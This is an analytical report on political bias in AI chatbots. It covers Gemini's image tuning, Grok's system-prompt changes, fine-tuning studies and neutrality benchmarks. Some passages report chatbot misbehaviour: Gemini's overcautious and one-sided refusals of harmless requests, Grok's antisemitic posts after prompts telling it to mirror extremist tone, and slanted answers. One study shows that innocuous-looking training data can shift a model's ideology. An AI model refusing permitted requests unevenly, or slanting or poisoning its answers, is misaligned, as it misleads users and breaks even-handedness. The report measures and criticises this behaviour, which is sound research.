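In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, wouldn't always produce one ethnicity. But MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini also produced racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Conservatives complained of a "woke" agenda, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the pictures often played down or left out white people.

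Google withdrew the feature on 22 February, about three weeks after launching it. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or added words to users' requests. That August, Google began restoring the ability to generate pictures of people, starting with paying users.

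This account is believable because a picture of a black Nazi soldier serves no obvious political aim. Google tried to correct one bias with a general instruction, and the model had no reliable way to identify the exceptions. The refusals are more serious. If Gemini drew black families on request but refused to draw white ones, as critics alleged, it treated similar requests differently, whether or not Google meant it to.

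### Grok's changing instructions

Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Its system prompt changed repeatedly in 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traced the results of the first three changes below. The fourth comes from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

| Date in 2025 | Instruction | What followed |
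|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Answers about the biggest spreaders of misinformation left Musk out |
| May | Give a specific response on a political topic | Replies about baseball and taxes brought up "white genocide" in South Africa |
| Early July | Assume that opinions from the media are biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler on 8 July |
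| 11 July | Do not blindly trust mainstream media | An answer that there are only two genders, three days after one that put the number at "potentially infinite" |

xAI explained each of the first three episodes differently. One of its engineers blamed the February instruction on an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May the company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification", and promised to publish its prompts and stop staff from changing them without review. In July Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users. xAI then blamed a code update on the night of 7 July, which had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder reported that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

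xAI's July explanation is incomplete. One of the instructions it blamed allowed the model to be politically incorrect. The company had added that instruction to its public prompt only days before the update, and restored it on 15 July. The instruction was probably not enough by itself to produce praise for Hitler, but it was dangerous when combined with an instruction to match the tone of extremist posts.

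The New York Times measured how far the prompts moved Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC under prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused much of the public version's slant.

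Musk's comments about Grok are unusually direct evidence that he intended to change its answers. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The version he released the next day named low birth rates, as Brookings recounts.

The changes did not make Grok consistently conservative. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok, the eighth, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

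### Why a narrow change spreads

After xAI gave Grok an instruction about trusting the media, Grok's answers on gender changed, even though the instruction didn't mention gender. One likely reason is that people who distrust mainstream media often share other political opinions, and a model trained on their writing learns which opinions go together. An instruction that fits one kind of writer can then shift the model's answers toward that kind of writer's views on other topics.

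In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 200 economics questions with free-market answers in dry academic prose. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Afterwards the model's answers also moved right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Training it on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. When the researchers put five of the training examples in the system prompt instead, the model moved in the same direction, but much less.

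The researchers used 85 prompts to probe for hard-right views and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original model scored 0.09, and the one trained on free-market economics scored 0.28. A model trained on answers about musical taste that favoured country music scored 0.65. But the free-market model also became more extreme on prompts that probed for hard-left views, rising from 0.11 to 0.31, so part of the effect may be a general loss of restraint rather than a move to the right.

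*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how training a model on one political issue could change its answers on others. It distinguishes units inside models that are involved in political topics generally from units tied to a single topic. Training on one issue could alter the general units, which also affect answers on other issues.

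Developers can't always predict the direction of such changes. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to prefer either coastal or southern teams. The researchers expected one to become more liberal and the other more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. Ordinary quality checks may also miss these side effects. In the economics experiment, the models' accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original.

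### What developers say tuning achieved

In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also said, according to interest.co.nz, that fewer than 1% of Llama 4's responses showed unequal refusals, and that the model gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3. A model can refuse fewer requests and still answer one side better, so the rates of unequal refusals and slanted answers are better measures of bias than the overall refusal rate. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change "a pretty blatant ideological play" to win the Trump administration's favour.

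That same month Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, he and Meta said the company had made great progress in reducing such bias, but they gave no figures. A false statement about one conservative is a serious error, but it doesn't show that a model leans left. Starbuck may well notice slant that conservatives care about, but a second adviser, from the left, would notice other things, much as Facebook's reviews by Kyl and Murphy turned up different complaints.

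OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". It tested its models with 500 prompts on 100 topics and reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It also found signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*. Most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of political responses were biased. Brookings objected that OpenAI had not published enough for others to repeat the test.

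Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, using matched requests from opposing sides. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude did the grading, so the company had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user asked.

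Google's high score came from a competitor, which makes it more credible than a company's claim about itself. Gemini also avoids showing a lean by declining to take positions, and it consistently refused to answer when Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused far more often than its predecessor. The mainstream chatbots that did answer still leaned left, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right since earlier tests. These results don't contradict the developers' figures, because a model can help both sides equally well with an essay and still pick left-leaning answers on a quiz that forces a choice.

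### Products built for one side

Some companies have tried to build chatbots with an openly conservative slant. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has one called Arya. Brookings found that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But it gave different answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them, and it often jumbled the wording of the options. A 2026 Washington Post test, however, found that Arya, like Grok, leaned left.

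Truth Search, the search tool on Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search service Perplexity. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its answers to a political quiz placed it on the left. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so they may have had little influence on the answer. Limiting a chatbot's sources is easier than retraining it, but here the limit mostly changed the citations.

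In October 2025 Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that Musk presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Each model's ratings showed more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's.

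Politicians from economically right-wing parties received more favourable articles on Grokipedia, while those from parties that support gay and transgender equality received less favourable ones. Wikipedia's articles favoured politicians from socially liberal parties, but the tilt was weaker. The researchers defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which could have favoured Wikipedia, but the models' ratings barely changed when the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs. Not checking the ratings against human readers' judgements was a bigger weakness. The models differed widely in how strictly they rated the articles, with Claude rating 25% of them neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

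Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used software to estimate how likely the writer of each sentence in American politicians' biographies was to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies and 53% of Democrats' scored as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For example, Grokipedia introduces Ohio governor Mike DeWine's signing of an abortion law with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which Wikipedia's account lacks.

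Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences between politicians instead of favouring a party. For members of Congress, they scored ideology from voting records, with liberals below zero and conservatives above, and in November 2026 found this relationship:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A politician with a score of −0.5 moves slightly left, and one at +0.5 moves clearly right. But a politician with a score of zero also moves right, and the shift only disappears at about −0.3. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates differences, but it also tilts right overall compared with Wikipedia. Some of the shift may not be bias, because the software can't distinguish a writer who supports a politician's views from one who describes them at greater length.

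Any slant in Grokipedia can also spread to other companies' chatbots. According to a count that Koch and Posztos quote, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, and developers may train future models on its articles.

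## Definitions and tests of neutrality for AI models

Anyone who says that Grokipedia tilts right or that ChatGPT tilts left has some idea of what a neutral text would look like. Researchers and developers have proposed several definitions of neutrality, and an answer that satisfies one can fail another. Two questions illustrate the conflicts. "Should the death penalty be abolished?" is mostly about values, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it. "Are humans the main cause of recent global warming?" is a factual question. The evidence strongly supports yes, which is also the answer American liberals are more likely to give.

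### Refusing, balancing and sticking to the facts

A model can refuse both questions. It favours nobody in that answer, and the user can see that it refused, but the person who asked about warming doesn't get a fact that the model could have supplied. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add that refusing can do harm, for instance when members of a minority group want to know their rights, and that a model which refuses only one side's requests is biased overall. The poems about Trump and Biden were an example of such one-sided refusal.

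Fisher and colleagues call a softer form of refusal "avoidance", in which the model offers a related fact instead of an answer. If asked what share of the budget should go to schools, it might reply that the current share is 30%. A reader may take this seemingly safe reply as an endorsement of 30%. OpenAI has moved away from refusing. The February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

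Presenting both sides works well for questions such as the death penalty. On global warming, giving the doubters' case as much room as the evidence against it could easily lead readers to conclude that scientists are split. This approach also requires someone to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Schaul reported that when the *Washington Post* asked six models in June 2026 whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Google's Gemini offered an argument in favour. Gemini's answer was the most neutral if balance is the only test, though many people would consider it the worst of the six.

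An even-handed model gives equally good help to someone who wants an essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and someone who wants an essay against abolition. This definition of neutrality doesn't require finding a middle position, but it leaves open what the model should do when a user simply asks whether the death penalty should be abolished. Equal help can also conflict with accuracy, as it does on the causes of global warming. A model that writes a confident essay blaming humans, but adds corrections to the essay blaming natural cycles, has helped one side less, but it has been more accurate than a model that wrote both with equal confidence.

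A developer can instead put accuracy first. That standard settles the question about warming but not the one about the death penalty. A model can report the research on deterrence and the number of wrongful convictions, but no study can determine how much weight retribution deserves. Accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness either, because an answer with no errors can still mislead by describing only innocent people on death row, or only murderers who killed again after release.

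Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, makes that point about true facts and also rejects the idea that a neutral model should persuade nobody. A model trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to withhold good arguments, or lie, whenever the user was about to learn something. Stray discusses an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several language models, none of them instructed to persuade, made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Whether that shift shows bias depends on its cause, because good arguments can legitimately change a vote but missing information shouldn't.

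### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a definition of neutrality that developers could measure with surveys. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it. The most neutral answer is the one with "maximum equal approval", which is the highest level of approval that every side reaches. In effect, an answer's score is its approval on the side that likes it least.

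Suppose 70% of people who want to abolish the death penalty approve of answer A, but only 40% of people who want to keep it do. For answer B, the figures are 60% and 58%. Stray's rule scores each answer by the lower of its two approval rates, so B wins by 58 to 40. If the two sides are the same size, a simple vote also picks B, with 59% approval overall against 55%. But if abolitionists make up 80% of the raters, A wins the vote with 64% approval against 59.6%. B still wins under Stray's rule, because the size of each side doesn't matter. Community Notes uses bridging for a similar reason.

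Stray also says the same percentage of each side should approve. Taken literally, this would favour an answer with 45% approval on both sides over answer B, which more people on both sides consider fair. Scoring each answer by the lower of its two approval percentages avoids that result.

Stray's definition works less well when the evidence favours one side. Suppose a plain statement that humans cause global warming wins approval from 85% of people who already believe it and 35% of those who don't, while a vaguer answer gets 60% and 50%. The definition would select the vaguer answer. A plain statement that also described the doubters' views accurately might do better, since Stray asks raters about fair inclusion rather than agreement. But it is unclear how many raters would separate the two. Raters who understood the scoring could also withhold approval until an answer leaned their way. Stray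 concedes that the method won't always give an ideal result and offers it as a default when there is no "more specific knowledge", which may leave room to treat questions like warming differently.

| Definition | Death penalty | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | No answer | No answer, although the evidence supplies one |
| Both sides | Arguments for and against | Doubters get as much room as the evidence |
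| Even-handedness | Equally good essays for either side | Equally good essays, one of them misleading |
| Accuracy first | Relevant facts but no verdict | Yes |
| Maximum equal approval | The summary both sides find fairest | Possibly vaguer than the evidence warrants |

### Why neutrality can only be approximated

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible under any definition. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that a model is neutral, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to establish. Training text and human raters also introduce biases. A model's answers vary between attempts, so one that is neutral on average can still give a user a slanted reply.

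Most of this argument is right, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. A developer can check whether a model helps two named sides equally well, even if politics has no neutral point. Fisher and colleagues themselves borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it.

Some of the eight apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting all reasonable views or labelling a slanted answer as slanted. Others apply to a whole system. Under what they call uniform neutrality, a model gives roughly the same answer whoever is asking:

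M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are what the model knows about two different users, for example, that one lives in Texas and the other in California. Reflective neutrality is the opposite policy, in which each user gets a model that shares their politics, so a developer can't follow both. The last approach seeks neutrality across the whole market, where models with different slants would balance one another. On that view, an openly conservative chatbot like Gab's Arya contributes to neutrality if it really is conservative.

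### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side on political questions when asked but should otherwise approach them objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that users and developers must request a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model should not adopt one by guessing at the user's preferences.

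OpenAI therefore rejects reflective neutrality as a default but allows it on request. A company could presumably build a partisan chatbot on OpenAI's model by writing the slant into its instructions, as long as the chatbot stayed within the Spec's other limits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a problem for neutrality because difficult cases are often those where people dispute whether a question is factual. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

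Anthropic sets out its neutrality policy in a constitution for its Claude models, the current version of which dates from January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold, in terms that supporters of those views would recognise. But the constitution rules out false balance, so where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

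Both policies put accuracy first on factual questions, ask for balance on questions of value and allow one-sided writing on request. This is probably the most sensible combination available, but it shifts the argument to which questions count as factual. National Review, for example, objected to ChatGPT stating "Transgender women are women" as settled fact.

A written policy also has to change what the model does. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their own developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% against the Model Spec. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions. These models are old now, but the method is still useful because it separates whether a model follows a rule from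 whether the rule is fair.

### Political questionnaires

In the oldest kind of test, researchers give a model a political quiz written for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has 62 statements, including one about whom economic globalisation should serve. Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website converts their answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Studies have repeatedly placed chatbots in the libertarian left.

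Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, checked how much such results depend on the way researchers give the test. They tested eight open models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 configurations for each model. The configurations varied in features such as the language, the instructions, the order of the options and the symbols for the answers. Most models still came out libertarian left on average, but changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Rewording the instructions or letting a model write out its reasoning before choosing an option also moved scores, so researchers can't separate a model's politics from these effects with a single run of the test.

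The researchers also reconstructed the quiz's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. A model that ignored the statements and always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about zero on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale. The order of the options alone would make it look fairly authoritarian.

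A model that answers at random scores near zero, in the centre, so a centrist score may mean only that the model can't take the test. The smallest Gemma model looked centrist, but exactly half of its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as they would if it were guessing. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% did. Larger models may therefore score further left partly because they understand the statements.

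### Ratings by people of both parties

Political quizzes force models to make a choice that most users never ask for. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University instead collected models' ordinary answers to 30 political questions and asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether the answers appeared slanted. For 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers.

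Because both parties agree, this is hard to dismiss as conservative touchiness. Hall told Schaul that people also preferred neutral answers, even over answers that matched their own party. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people instead preferred models that reinforced their views. Both findings could be true, since people may value balance more when rating an answer for a survey than when choosing a chatbot to talk to every day.

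The weakness of rating perceived slant is that an answer can seem slanted without treating the two sides unequally. If conservatives are more likely to doubt that humans cause global warming, a correct answer about its cause may well look left-wing to many raters. Ratings work best on value questions, which have no correct answer that raters could mistake for slant.

### The Washington Post's test

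In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the same researchers' questions to six models but limited the answers to 30 words. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
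| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. In other answers, it endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and replacing the electoral college with a popular vote. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

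With 30 questions, one answer changes a model's score by more than three points, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by far more. The *Post* also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model classify the repeat answers. The shares stayed fairly stable across repeats, and the classifier agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases.

Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. This objection is fair and probably applies to GPT-5.5 as well. Still, Gemini fitted two arguments into 30 words, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. The test shows which argument a model keeps when space is short. The instructions also called the answer an "essay", which may have led some models to argue a case.

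OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The *Post* accessed the models through the interface for software developers, so ChatGPT's ordinary users may get different answers.

The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model would have to distort the facts to include them. That may explain a few answers, but not the ones on taxes or the electoral college, where the dispute is about values.

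### Anthropic's matched requests

Anthropic's November 2025 test uses about 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A second model then grades whether the tested model was equally thorough and equally willing to help in both replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on that measure, but in a separate count, only 28% of its replies acknowledged the opposing argument. A model can evidently treat both sides equally while giving each a one-sided text.

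Outside researchers have since used the same approach. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. One request was for a news article on climate change that supported environmental policies. A Gemini model graded 12,318 pairs and rated 14.5% of them uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. The unevenness on particular topics ran in the same direction in all 11 models. Refusals don't explain it, since the four models that almost never refused showed it too.

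The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. When three judges from different developers graded the same pairs, the share they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That 11-point spread is wider than the eight-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results. The judges agreed, however, about which topics were worst. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more even-handed, but a topic that every judge scores poorly deserves attention.

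Any two long replies differ somewhat, even when politics plays no part. To allow for this, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) included control pairs of countries in *Poli-Bias*. They described imaginary breaches of international law to seven models, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the victim. A judge scored the difference between the two replies from 0 to 15. The controls were fictional countries or peaceful neighbours, such as France and Germany, while the other pairs were countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine.

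Every model treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. But Qwen's total score was 4.96, so more than half of its unevenness also appeared with the control countries and can't be attributed to politics. A refusal counted as unequal treatment only if the model refused for one country and not the other. A test of left-right bias could likewise use matched requests about a nonpartisan dispute as the control.

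### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI designed its October 2025 test to examine how a user's wording might affect a model's answers. For each of 100 topics, it wrote questions in five versions: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal version asked about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version said the country was being invaded.

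GPT-5 then graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a valid reason

The overall bias score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

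The five faults amount to a working definition of "bias", so the press critique *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* is slightly unfair in objecting that the company never defines the term. But the faults mostly describe how a model conducts a conversation. The overall score also doesn't show which side a model favors, so a model that always left out the conservative side could get the same score as one that left out each side half the time. Critics who accuse ChatGPT of leaning left want to know which of these it does.

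OpenAI tested only answers that don't rely on web searches, and it began with American English. It says early results suggest that the main types of bias are similar in other regions. Users in other countries can't tell from this how much bias to expect, or in which direction.

### Neutrality in other languages

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured whether a model treats the same stance as neutral in every language. They asked each model, in each language and on each topic, for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against and ten neutral ones. Software then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's own passages for and against. A consistent model's neutral passages would fall at about the same point on the line in every language.

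Of the variation in the models' responses that could be traced to language, topic or model, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the choice of model. A user who switched languages would usually see a bigger change than one who switched companies. No language was consistently conservative or liberal, because the direction of the shift depended on the topic. The pattern was fairly similar in all 11 models, so it probably wasn't caused by any one developer's choices.

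These percentages leave out about 88% of the total variation, which was among passages on the same topic, from the same model and in the same language. Those passages differed mainly because the researchers had worded the requests differently. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded translation could have shifted all their results together. People's ratings of individual passages matched the software's only weakly, although the match was better for averages across a topic.

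In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, such as who is justified in the dispute between Greece and Turkey over islands in the Aegean. In international disputes, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, though, the model held the same position however the researchers asked. The study also reports that models almost always took a side, but many of its questions offered a choice between two countries, which discourages a balanced reply.

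### Passing one test and failing another

The same model can produce such different results. Suppose researchers test a model on ten issues with two matched requests each, one from the left and one from the right. It writes 20 equally good essays and scores 100% for even-handedness. The researchers then ask it one open question on each issue, with a limit of 30 words. Eight of its answers give only a left-wing argument and two give both sides, so by the *Post*'s method 80% lean left.

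Both results are correct, because matched requests measure what the model does when the user has chosen a side, while open questions measure what it does when the user hasn't. A model that answered every open question with both sides but refused to write essays for conservatives would get the opposite results, passing the *Post*'s test and failing Anthropic's.

Something like the first case seems to have happened with real models. GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's test, but its successor GPT-5.5 did worst on the *Post*'s. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's test, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers on the *Post*'s. The comparison is loose because the two tests covered different versions of the models. Which result matters more depends on the use. Someone drafting a speech needs the same quality of help whichever side they are on, while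 someone deciding how to vote on a ballot measure needs a fair answer to an open question.

### When a developer chooses its own test

Developers have mostly tested their models against their own policies. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity standards in its Model Spec and used them to refine the instructions for the grader, which was another OpenAI model. Its score therefore measures how close a reply comes to OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Anthropic wants Claude to help both sides equally and tests for that. Meta wanted Llama to answer more political questions and reported how rarely it refused them. Because these tests differ, each company can truthfully report progress, but customers can't use the results to tell whose model is the most neutral.

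When a company trains its models on its own test, improvement on that test may not carry over to others. OpenAI wrote that it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models, so some improvement on it was to be expected. Eight months after OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was close to objective on neutral questions, the *Post* found GPT-5.5 the most one-sided of six models on questions that were mostly quite neutral in tone.

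Commercial interest may also affect which results a company releases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a bad score for political bias would risk both kinds of harm. This doesn't make the published figures false, and some were unfavorable to the company that released them. Anthropic reported that two competitors had scored better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI disclosed that charged liberal questions affected its models most, a finding that conservative critics could use against the company. But outsiders can't see any tests that a company ran and didn't publish.

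A test would be more convincing if someone who doesn't sell the models ran it and finalized the questions before seeing any answers. It would include matched requests and open questions, in many wordings and several languages, with control pairs and more than one judge. None of the tests above does all of this. Until one does, a buyer who asks a developer for evidence of neutrality without naming a test can expect results from the test on which the developer's model does best.

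## How governments press AI developers over political outputs

The US government now asks developers for evidence of neutrality before it buys their models. It has also proposed treating hidden political steering as consumer deception. Members of Congress and state officials have demanded that developers explain particular answers their models gave. Officials have leverage over AI developers that they rarely had over social media platforms, because the developers want to sell to government agencies.

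### Two principles for federal purchases

The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

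The neutrality principle combines two standards, one for the model and one for the developer's intent. Suppose a model has picked up a left-wing slant from its training text and usually argues against the death penalty when asked an open question about it. The developer hasn't violated the intent standard, but the model is hardly neutral. The order leaves agencies to decide which standard applies in such a case.

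The principles apply to any ideology, but the order's examples all concern the left. The concepts it objects to include critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. Two of the three failures it describes match the complaints about Gemini's pictures of people. The order gives contracting officers no guidance on what a forbidden right-wing slant looks like.

Vendors get some protection. They can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). If a vendor breaks the contract, the agency must allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before terminating. If the agency then terminates, the vendor pays for removing the model.

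### What vendors have to document

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought runs the White House budget office, and officials usually call this memo of 11 December 2025 by its number, M-26-04. Agencies that want to buy a language model must request at least four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
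- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for example when the public will use the model. It may request the system prompt, details of content filters, the results of bias tests and a list of any training done abroad. It may also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including American states and foreign countries.

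The memo mentions pairs of political prompts as one way to test for bias, but it doesn't require that test or set a passing score, so vendors can largely choose which results to submit.

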